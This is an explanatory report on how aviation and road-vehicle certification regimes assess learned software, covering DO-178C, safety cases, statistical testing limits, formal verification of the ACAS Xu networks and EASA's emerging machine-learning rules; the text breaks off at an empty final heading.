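# How Certification Regimes for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems Assess Verifiability and Auditability

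## What a certifier asks for, and why learned software is hard to certify

Certification is an authority's formal decision that a system meets stated requirements and may enter use. Airliners need it, and cars, trains and weapons need it in various forms. Engineers support the decision through assurance, which means gathering evidence until the decision-makers have justified confidence that the system has some property, usually that it is safe enough.

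Autonomous systems are hard to fit into this arrangement because they choose their own actions in situations that nobody programmed in advance, and many of them rely on learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The usual example is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The main standards for safety-critical software date from before this technology spread, and they are based on the assumption that a person wrote every line and could say what it was for.

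### Who takes part, and by which route

The applicant asks for approval and must supply the evidence. Often the applicant makes the whole aircraft or vehicle, while the supplier of a part has most of the knowledge about how that part came to behave as it does. An authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), decides whether to grant approval. An independent assessor, who did not build the system, may also examine the evidence.

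Civil aviation requires prior approval, so no airliner carries passengers until the authority has accepted the evidence. The United States uses self-declaration for road vehicles. The manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards and puts it on sale, and the regulator intervenes afterwards, through investigations and recalls, if it suspects a problem. In military acceptance, a defence ministry or armed service judges the test results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk, so the customer and the authority are part of the same government.

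The certification route determines when outsiders see the evidence. An aviation applicant has to present it before the aircraft carries passengers, while a carmaker under self-declaration may not have to show much until after a crash, when much depends on what the vehicle recorded.

### Checking, understanding and recording

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, distinguishes verification ("did we build the thing right?") from validation ("did we build the right thing?"). A car that stops for every test dummy in its specification passes verification. If the specification left out people in wheelchairs, validation should catch the omission.

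Verifiability is how far anyone can check claims about a system by proof, analysis or test. Interpretability is how far a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. Explainability is how far a particular person can be given a usable account of what the system did and why. The account has to suit that person, because a pilot needs a few words in two seconds, while an investigator can take a month. Auditability is how far an outsider can use records to reconstruct and check how the developer built a system and what the system did in service.

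Two imaginary braking systems show how auditability and interpretability can differ. In the first car, a neural network controls the brakes using camera images. A recorder keeps every image, every brake command and the network's version number, and the manufacturer has archived the training data. After a collision, an investigator can replay the images, reproduce the wrong command and confirm which version of the network issued it. This makes the system highly auditable, but it is barely interpretable because she still cannot find out why the network mistook a man in a dark coat for a shadow.

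The second car brakes whenever the radar distance to an obstacle, divided by the closing speed, drops below 1.5 seconds. Anybody can understand that rule, and an engineer can verify it on paper. But the car keeps no records, so after a collision an auditor cannot establish whether the radar detected the pedestrian, or even whether the garage had installed the right software.

A demand for "transparency" can mean keeping records or making the software understandable, and these require very different work from a supplier. Any system can have records, though keeping them requires storage and discipline. Whether software can be understood depends on what kind it is, and a developer may have to give up some performance to make it understandable. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report by about thirty researchers, describes a compromise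 between methods built on explicit rules, which are often easier to verify, and learned methods, which typically cope better with large problems.

### How conventional avionics software gets its approval

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published in December 2011 by the American standards body RTCA and issued in Europe by EUROCAE as the equivalent ED-12C. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), following DO-178C is an acceptable but not the only way to show that software complies with the airworthiness rules. An applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

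The process starts with a system safety assessment, which examines how the failure of a function would affect the aircraft. The severity of that effect determines the software's assurance level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). The level sets how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of these need independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, and the coverage column comes from the trade site Hardware AI Review.

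| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statement |

Going from Level C to Level A adds only nine objectives but roughly quadruples the number that a second person must check. Level D, for minor failures, has a much shorter list and requires no structural coverage.

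Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning when it is below 500 feet with the landing gear up. Developers break this requirement into more detailed ones, then write code and tests for them. Under DO-178C, they keep links in both directions between the requirements, code and tests, which is called traceability. A reviewer can follow the links down from the requirements to check that none was missed, and up from the code to check that all of it serves a requirement.

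Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the tests exercised. Suppose a warning should sound when the aircraft is low and the gear is up, but the programmer typed "or" instead of "and". Statement coverage requires every line to run at least once. A single test with the aircraft low and the gear up does that, but the warning sounds as it should, so the test misses the bug. Decision coverage requires the condition to be both true and false across the tests, so the tester adds a case with the aircraft high and the gear down. The warning correctly stays silent, so the tests still miss the bug. Modified condition/decision coverage requires tests showing that each part of the condition can change the outcome by itself. The tester must now also try the aircraft high with the gear up, which reveals the bug because the warning sounds in normal cruise. Structural coverage also exposes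 code that no requirement-based test reaches, which may do something nobody asked for.

The applicant sends the authority a core set of documents, including the plan, and must make the rest available on request. The applicant must still produce the evidence if the FAA decides not to take part in the detailed liaison on a project, as it may.

Tables of software levels often list a failure rate beside each letter, with one in a billion per hour or less for level A. That rate applies to the aircraft function, and nobody measures the software against it. Developers do more checking on level A software, and the authority accepts the extra rigour in place of a measured rate.

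### What happens to the checks when the software is a trained network

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE compared existing aviation standards with machine learning in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The committee's later slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), list three assumptions in those standards that a trained model violates: engineers work from stated knowledge, people produce designs that other people can read, and code traces back to a function.

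*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) goes through the individual objectives of DO-178C with a neural network in mind. It assumes that the developers finish training before the aircraft flies and then freeze the weights. It also treats the finished network as the most detailed layer of requirements, from which a programmer can write code directly, because the network is only additions and multiplications.

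Learned software fails on traceability first. In the landing gear example, a reviewer can point to the line of code that implements the requirement. In a network that recognises runway signs, no single weight corresponds to "detect a stop sign at 50 metres", because the behaviour is spread across all the weights, and a training algorithm set their values. According to Dstl, much of the missing specification is in the training data, which expresses the requirements only imprecisely, through examples.

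DO-178C also has reviewers read the detailed requirements for accuracy and consistency. When those requirements are a table of weights, reviewers cannot interpret them, and for the same reason nobody can show that the tests cover them.

Structural coverage is trivially easy to achieve for a neural network. The network's code is a few loops that run from beginning to end on every input, and differences in behaviour come from the data. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, also warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree. An applicant could therefore truthfully report perfect coverage after a single test. This seems worse than a check that cannot be done, because the applicant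 can satisfy the requirement without the reader learning anything.

DO-178C lets developers treat a file as configuration data if it alters a program's behaviour without altering its code. They must then verify all behaviour that results from the file. This is practical for a small table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for the weights of a large network.

Learned software can also be harder to repair. When ordinary code fails a test, engineers can follow the trace links back to a line they can fix. Dstl points out that with a network, it can be hard to know what to change. The usual remedy is more training, but that may change any of the weights, which puts earlier test results in doubt. The aircraft also rarely uses the computer that trained the network. Flight hardware may store numbers less precisely, so somebody has to show that the network in the aircraft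 still behaves like the one that was trained.

Much of the certification process still works for learned software, including planning, configuration management and quality assurance. Testing against the high-level requirements also works as before, because the tester needs to know only what the system should do.

That is enough for level D. The objectives for detailed requirements do not apply at that level, and Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a frozen network can meet all the objectives that do. Their conclusion is sound, but it owes little to progress in understanding networks, because level D never requires developers to answer the questions that a network makes unanswerable. Collins Aerospace has since used this approach for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA approved a means of compliance for it at level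 D without relaxing the rigour required at that level.

Level C is harder but still seems achievable. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) covers a network that reads airport signs and examines 23 objectives that take effect at level C. The developers met 14 directly. For another four, which concern tests of the executable code, they tested the network model instead. They justified the last five on architectural grounds, because other parts of the system limit the harm a wrong answer can do.

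Learned software cannot yet be certified at levels A and B. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) find compatibility with existing processes only up to level C, for selected applications, and say that higher levels need methods made for machine learning. The joint committee's standard, ED-324, also stops at level C and excludes systems that keep learning in service. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

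### The safety case

DO-178C gives the applicant a list of objectives to meet. When no list fits the system, the applicant can argue for safety directly in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as test results. The argument is the rule that connects the two and gives a reader grounds to believe the claim.

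Here is a very small one, for a driverless shuttle on a university campus.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In dry daylight, at no more than 20 km/h on the campus route, the shuttle is safe enough around pedestrians. |
| Argument | The shuttle hits a pedestrian only if the camera network misses the person and the radar monitor, which brakes for anything within six metres, fails as well. Both are rare, and they do not tend to happen together. |
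| Evidence | 3,000 staged crossings in which the network missed nobody; a code review and track tests of the monitor; brake measurements. |
| Counterargument | Every volunteer in the staged crossings was an adult. |

The radar monitor is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted part can overrule a less trusted one. The explicit objection in the last row is called a defeater in Assurance 2.0, a method that *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies to cars. The applicant must either answer the objection, here by testing with child-sized dummies, or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

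The claim could be false even if all the evidence in the table were true, because the argument relies on an assumption, stated in the phrase "do not tend to happen together", that may be wrong. The main merit of the form is that somebody has to write down this assumption, which would have been hidden in a heap of test reports. But the form cannot make anyone doubt it. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes draw up the diagrams afterwards, to document decisions they have already made, and the same complaint has been made in British military aviation. Dstl offers a sensible test of good faith: a team that has found no evidence against its own system probably has not looked hard enough.

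Learned systems are also hard to fit into a classical safety case, which describes a fixed, fully specified design and stays more or less valid until the next redesign. Lee and colleagues observe that developers of modern AI often discover what a system can do only after training it, and that a system may depend on another company's model, which can change without notice.

### How much testing would be enough

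The shuttle's 3,000 crossings come from a formula. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate r per unit of exposure, where a unit may be an hour, a mile or a crossing. The probability of seeing no failure in n units is then e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than r, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system failing at rate r would manage it at most 5% of the time:

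e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

For a miss rate of one in a thousand, that gives 3,000 crossings without a miss.

For airliners the target is far lower. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure of one in a billion comes from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours from all systems together. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could kill, so each may occur at most once in a billion hours. Regulators call such an event "extremely improbable", which Sassofia (2024), a training firm, explains as not expected to happen in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type.

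For r = 10⁻⁹, the formula gives three billion flight hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft flying day and night about 340,000 years, or a thousand aircraft about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument at NASA in 1993 for a target ten times stricter: a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They also showed that extrapolating from a program's improvement as people remove bugs would not make the testing practical. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the first six bugs were removed. Extending that trend to the target, they found that 23 bugs would have to be removed, and that finding the last one would take about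 340,000 years of testing.

A system that rarely receives inputs can be an exception. If it receives one input a day and a tester can run each in a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 1.3 years of testing. This doesn't help with a flight control computer, which receives ten or more inputs a second. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one important case, and that merely following a standard in such a case can mean missing a chance to reduce risk. He grants that measurement will not be practical everywhere. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

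Testing road vehicles this way would still take years. The United States had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023, or one every 79 million miles. By the same formula, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take nearly eleven years to cover that distance. A single death during the test, regardless of fault, would raise the requirement to about 375 million miles.

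A large commercial fleet can cover such distances, but only by carrying the public, and the authority wanted the answer before that happened. The miles must also come from the same system and from conditions similar to its intended use, since driving on dry motorways proves little about driving in a city in the rain. Dstl warns that any change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware means testing again, yet a company that relies on machine learning may retrain its network every few weeks. Strictly, each new version has no test miles unless someone can justify counting the old ones, which more driving cannot do.

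The natural response is to divide the reliability requirement between separate channels, as the shuttle's designers did. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, they will fail together once in 10 billion hours. Each channel then needs only 300,000 hours of failure-free testing, or about four months with a hundred units. But Butler and Finelli found no way to show independence by experiment at such low rates, because joint failures are too rare to observe. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence based on the design, using different sensors, different operating principles, and a monitor simple enough to verify in full. For some small neural networks, mathematical proof can provide part of the evidence.

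Authorities have long accepted that some safety figures cannot be calculated. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on safety assessment for large aircraft, exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from the usual link between severity and probability. Evacuations have too many possible causes for anyone to calculate their probability, so the FAA requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead.

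## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a neural network

Mathematical proof can replace some testing if a neural network is small and has an exact specification. Researchers have often tried this on experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks meet both conditions, with only a few hundred units each, so they show roughly the most that a certifier can expect from proof today.

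### The table and the networks that imitate it

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Its planned successor is ACAS X, and ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft. The designers described encounters as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes, rather than writing a rule for each kind of encounter. An optimisation program then calculated the best advice for each situation, producing a huge lookup table.

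The table is too large to store on the aircraft. Christensen and colleagues put the full output at hundreds of gigabytes, and even a version reduced by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 GB. One current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the networks need less than 3 MB.

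The system works from seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers picked nine values for the time and trained a separate network for each combination of time and previous advisory. With five possible advisories, this makes 45 networks, each with the other five quantities as inputs. A network's five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one is 3. Each network has 300 hidden units, in six layers of 50, and about 13,000 adjustable parameters.

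Developers had already run 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because the inputs vary continuously, so a network could give wrong outputs between the tested points.

### How a verifier works

A verifier needs a property, which links a constraint on the inputs to a constraint on the outputs. An example is "if the intruder is close and directly ahead, 'clear of conflict' does not have the lowest score". The verifier searches for an input that satisfies the first constraint but violates the second. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every input that satisfies the first constraint. It may also run out of time before doing either.

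The problem is hard because the hidden units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and outputs that sum if it is positive (active) or zero otherwise (inactive). A ReLU is linear in either case, so once every unit's case is known, the whole network is linear and a standard algorithm can solve the problem quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

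Their small example network has one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

A = max(0, x)

B = max(0, −x)

y = A + B

Suppose x is the intruder's distance in miles to the right of the aircraft's path, with negative numbers for the left. The output y is then the sideways distance on either side. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1.

A verifier usually begins with an estimate that takes little computation. A and B are each at most 1, so y is at most 2. This is true but doesn't help, because it doesn't reflect that A and B cannot both be large at once. The verifier then splits unit A into its two cases.

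- If A is active, x is between 0 and 1. Then −x is not positive, so B is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If A is inactive, x is between −1 and 0. Then A is 0 and B is −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case contains a violation, so the property holds for every x in the range, including values that nobody will test. One split was enough because settling A also settled B. If the limit were 0.8 instead of 1, the verifier would return x = 0.9 from the first case as a counterexample, because it gives y = 0.9.

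Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, so a certifier who accepts such a claim is trusting the verifier.

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, delays splitting as long as possible. It starts from a guess that may break some of the ReLU rules, repairs the broken ones one at a time, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. To check whether an x between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5, it sets the output to 0.5, adjusts the hidden units and then the input to match, and arrives at x = 0.5 without splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

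### What Reluplex found in 2017

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Some applied to nearly all the networks and others to just one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
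| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in other regions | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

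The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault. The network's output differed from the table's, as simulations had already suggested, and the plan was to retrain the network.

The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be acceptable, and the mistake was in the property. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may tell an aircraft that is already turning to keep turning even though the intruder is far away. A proof verifies a network against a property, but somebody still has to validate the property by checking whether it describes what pilots and controllers need.

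The study also tested local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's advisory. The verifier tries to prove that every input within a distance δ of a chosen input produces the same advisory. Of five inputs tested on one network, three passed at every δ up to 0.1, while the other two failed at 0.05. Verification time rises steeply with the size of the region. For one input, the proof took six seconds at δ = 0.01 and four hours at δ = 0.1. Verifying global robustness, which covers all inputs at once, was feasible only for smaller networks.

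These results partly fill a gap that DO-178C leaves for learned software. A proof assures reviewers that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, anywhere in the stated region, which they could not learn by reading its weights. But the ten properties describe only part of what the system should do, so a network could satisfy them all and still give bad advice elsewhere.

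### Faster verifiers, and EASA's interest in them

The runs that finished in 2017 took about ten days of computing in total. Since 2020 an annual competition called VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on shared problems, including these. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, finding proofs for 139 and counterexamples for 47. Each problem had a limit of 116 seconds, so the whole set takes at most six hours. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since the best programs now work through many cases at once on graphics processors.

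This speed is useful because retraining a network puts its earlier test results in doubt. A developer who retrains a network of this size can repeat every proof overnight, whereas a carmaker cannot repeat 240 million miles of driving.

Larger networks are still difficult to verify. The best program solved 38 of the 60 problems in one deliberately hard set, which uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust.

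EASA and Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, studied these methods in a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023). According to EASA's summary, proof can support several of the agency's objectives for machine learning, on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The demonstration used a network that estimates a mechanical bearing's remaining working life for maintenance crews on the ground. The report recommends no particular tool, and EASA concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. ACAS Xu is one of three test cases in another EASA research project.

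Collins had a commercial interest in the result. Its slides about the project list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the goals (Collins Aerospace, 2023). Still, the VNN-COMP competition supports the optimism for networks of this size. Collins has supplied it with three bearing-life networks and properties such as monotonicity (for example, signs of more wear should never raise the estimate). In 2026, seven programs solved all 62 problems.

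### Bugs and rounding errors

Verifiers can have bugs. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The overall winner made one such error, and the fourth-place program made 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although an AI coding assistant wrote it over two months. However, the organisers can usually detect a false proof only if a rival program finds a counterexample, so some of the problem sets now contain hidden counterexamples or have answers known in advance.

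It would be better if verifiers wrote out their proofs in a form that a small, separate program could check. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and Ladner and colleagues still describe it as a longer-term goal.

Rounding is a subtler problem, because a proof usually treats the network's arithmetic as exact, while a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. In the common single-precision format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, but changing the order to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

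Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrects it if necessary, but Katz and colleagues admit that this does not guarantee a correct result. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) warns that an attacker could use such errors to get an unsafe network past a verifier.

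Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that even a verifier that tracks its own rounding errors proves properties of an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while the aircraft runs one that rounds. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and these fooled every verifier they tested.

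Those networks were sabotaged, and an honest supplier is unlikely to build one by accident. In an ordinary network, rounding should matter mainly where two scores are almost equal. Its effect is also easier to bound if the flight computer always performs the same operations in the same order. Szász and colleagues show for simple sums that a verifier can bound the rounded result when this order is known, and they mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as an alternative. An applicant who keeps the arithmetic fixed and proves each property with some margin has a reasonable answer to this objection.

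The competition has also had to deal with rounding. It used to accept counterexamples that broke the constraints by a tiny amount, so one program could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. A program still scores points if the output misses its constraint by a tiny amount, but the organisers no longer treat that result as evidence against another program's proof.

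### Good advice and safe encounters

Each of the ten Reluplex properties concerns a single advisory. But whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond, in a closed loop where each turn changes the network's next input.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used verifiers to bound the outputs of neural networks inspired by ACAS X, then calculated every way an encounter could unfold. They proved that the networks were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within certain limits. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

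The original ACAS Xu networks did worse. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, generously assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from near-collisions, with the aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards to see whether any could begin with the aircraft more than ten nautical miles apart. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. Whenever they found a path to a near-collision, they replayed it with the original networks and no rounding.

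Finding a near-collision that the original networks actually produced usually took less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the uncrewed aircraft was already moving out of its way when the system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path.

Random simulation rarely finds such cases. When the two aircraft started at different heights, Bak and Tran saw about one near-collision in 21 million simulated encounters. The usual measure compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system, and a system can score well while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Some such collisions may be acceptable, since no system can protect an aircraft from a faster one deliberately steered at it. But the certifier should know about these cases before deciding, and proof methods are good at finding them.

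Bak and Tran also proved the rounded version of the system safe when the uncrewed aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles an hour, faster than airliners cruise), after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The original networks failed again at 964 feet per second. The proof checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 feet per second each can cross the whole danger zone in half a second. A near-collision could therefore fall between two checks, though Bak and Tran say known methods could close this gap.

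Their most useful suggestion for a supplier is to build the rounding into the product. The system then behaves like a large lookup table, so the developer can run the network on every possible input. This works for a network of any size and avoids most of the arithmetic problems, but it slightly worsens performance and is practical only when there are few inputs. Other closed-loop methods don't need the rounding, though they still deal with small controllers. One test case in *Closing the Loop* (2026) is a cruise control network with five layers of 20 units.

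### A camera has no lookup table

The ACAS Xu table gives the right advice for every situation it lists, so a developer can use it as an exact specification. Christensen and colleagues do this with a "Safety Net". They run the network on every entry in the table and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks these corrections before using the network. In tests on simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, the best networks got at least 97% of entries right. The combined system was nearly a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice. It matches the table at every listed point, but the check does not cover situations between those points.

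Nobody can write such a table for camera images. Even a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 inputs, and the network is needed because no formula defines which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian.

Researchers often prove local robustness instead. They take a photograph with a known label and prove that no small change to the pixels can alter the network's answer. One classifier in Ladner and colleagues' report labels 84% of its test images correctly, but its answers are both correct and provably stable for only 66% of them when each pixel may change by less than 1% of its range. Such a proof does not cover photographs outside the test set. A stable answer can also be wrong, since a network may miss a pedestrian in the original photograph and in every slightly altered version of it.

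The changes can also be more realistic than altered pixels. One VNN-COMP problem set covers small movements of an indoor robot's camera, but the movements are as small as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

Another approach puts an image-generating network in front of the network under test. In one VNN-COMP problem set, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then checks whether the network under test estimates roughly the same distance from the picture. This allows the specification to be written in terms of real quantities again, and the two leading programs solved 20 of the 21 problems. However, the proof covers only the pictures that the generator can draw. If it can't produce a low sun on a wet road, for example, the proof doesn't apply to those conditions. Someone still has to show by other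 means that the generated pictures represent what the camera will see.

NASA has tried to obtain specifications from the trained network itself. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes a tool called Prophecy, which looks for conditions under which the network always gives a certain output and then tries to prove that they guarantee that output. Reviewers can read these conditions, but a person still has to decide whether the network should behave as they describe.

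Brat also warns that the images a network sees in service may differ statistically from its training images, for example when it has to identify runways or spot debris on them. A developer who assumes they are alike will be overconfident. The NASA team therefore made several test sets that differed from the training data to varying degrees, and measured how performance fell as the difference grew. This is ordinary testing, but it addresses how the network copes with scenes unlike those it learned from, which the proofs do not.

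## Europe's aviation rules for machine learning

Most of the learned components that suppliers want to put in aircraft are too large or too vaguely specified for the kind of proof that works on ACAS Xu. EASA has therefore tried to define what other evidence would be enough. Its approach, called learning assurance, applies as much scrutiny to the data and training as older standards apply to code. Some certification projects already use it, but most of the framework is not yet law.

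### Which texts bind an applicant

The central text is Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024. It sets out objectives for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and suggests ways to meet many of these objectives. The paper is not binding by itself, and EASA warns that following the guidance does not guarantee approval.

EASA's Concept Paper is guidance, but it can become binding within a particular project. When the existing rules do not cover a novel feature, EASA can add a special condition, which the applicant has to satisfy like any other requirement. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition under the rules for small aeroplanes, written after EASA received a proposal to use a neural network. The three-page document has almost no technical content of its own. It requires the applicant to comply with every applicable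 objective in Issue 1 of the Concept Paper, the 2021 version. Objectives that the guidance says a supplier "should" meet may therefore become mandatory once a project begins.

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and is a step toward permanent rules. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, a general law in force since August 2024. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight among the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

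A second proposal will connect this general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation, as EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations or sets of rules to amend, covering areas from aircraft design to ground handling.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules). EASA's consultation page still lists Issue 3 as "proposed", and the new regulations build on Issue 2, so suppliers most need to understand Issue 2.

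### Who holds authority, and how bad a failure would be

EASA classifies systems by how much authority the user keeps. Authority here means being able to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the system does | Example | User's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | A display that marks nearby aircraft | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose | An adviser that suggests a diversion airport | Full |
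| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself, while the user supervises and can intervene in any action | A virtual co-pilot | Partial |
| 3A | Runs the operation, while the user can step in after an alert | Several drones under one operator | Limited |
| 3B | Runs the operation alone | A fully autonomous flight | None, as there is no user |

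EASA (2026) also describes a Level 0 in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. This level covers software that processes information without interacting directly with a user or influencing a decision.

Each system has a fixed level based on the most it can do, even if it rarely does so. When in doubt, the applicant has to assume the higher level. But the applicant should classify the task the user would recognise, not every internal function. Otherwise a simple traffic display might count as autonomous because no pilot supervises its image filter.

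At Levels 1 and 2 the user oversees everything and remains accountable, as today. EASA accepts that Level 3 will need new thinking about accountability. That work may not be urgent. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

A Level 1A display has no authority, but it could still contribute to a collision if pilots rely on it and it misses an aircraft. EASA therefore also uses the assurance levels from A to D to account for criticality. In Issue 2, EASA accepts only levels C and D for networks trained on labelled examples, and only level D for unsupervised learning, in which software looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

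EASA also does not let engineers combine two independent parts inside a learned component to reach a higher assurance level than either part meets alone, as they sometimes can in conventional design. For example, two level D networks that check each other do not together meet level C.

The AI level mainly determines what explanations the system must give its user, while criticality mainly determines how much evidence the developers must provide about the network itself.

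### Learning assurance, step by step

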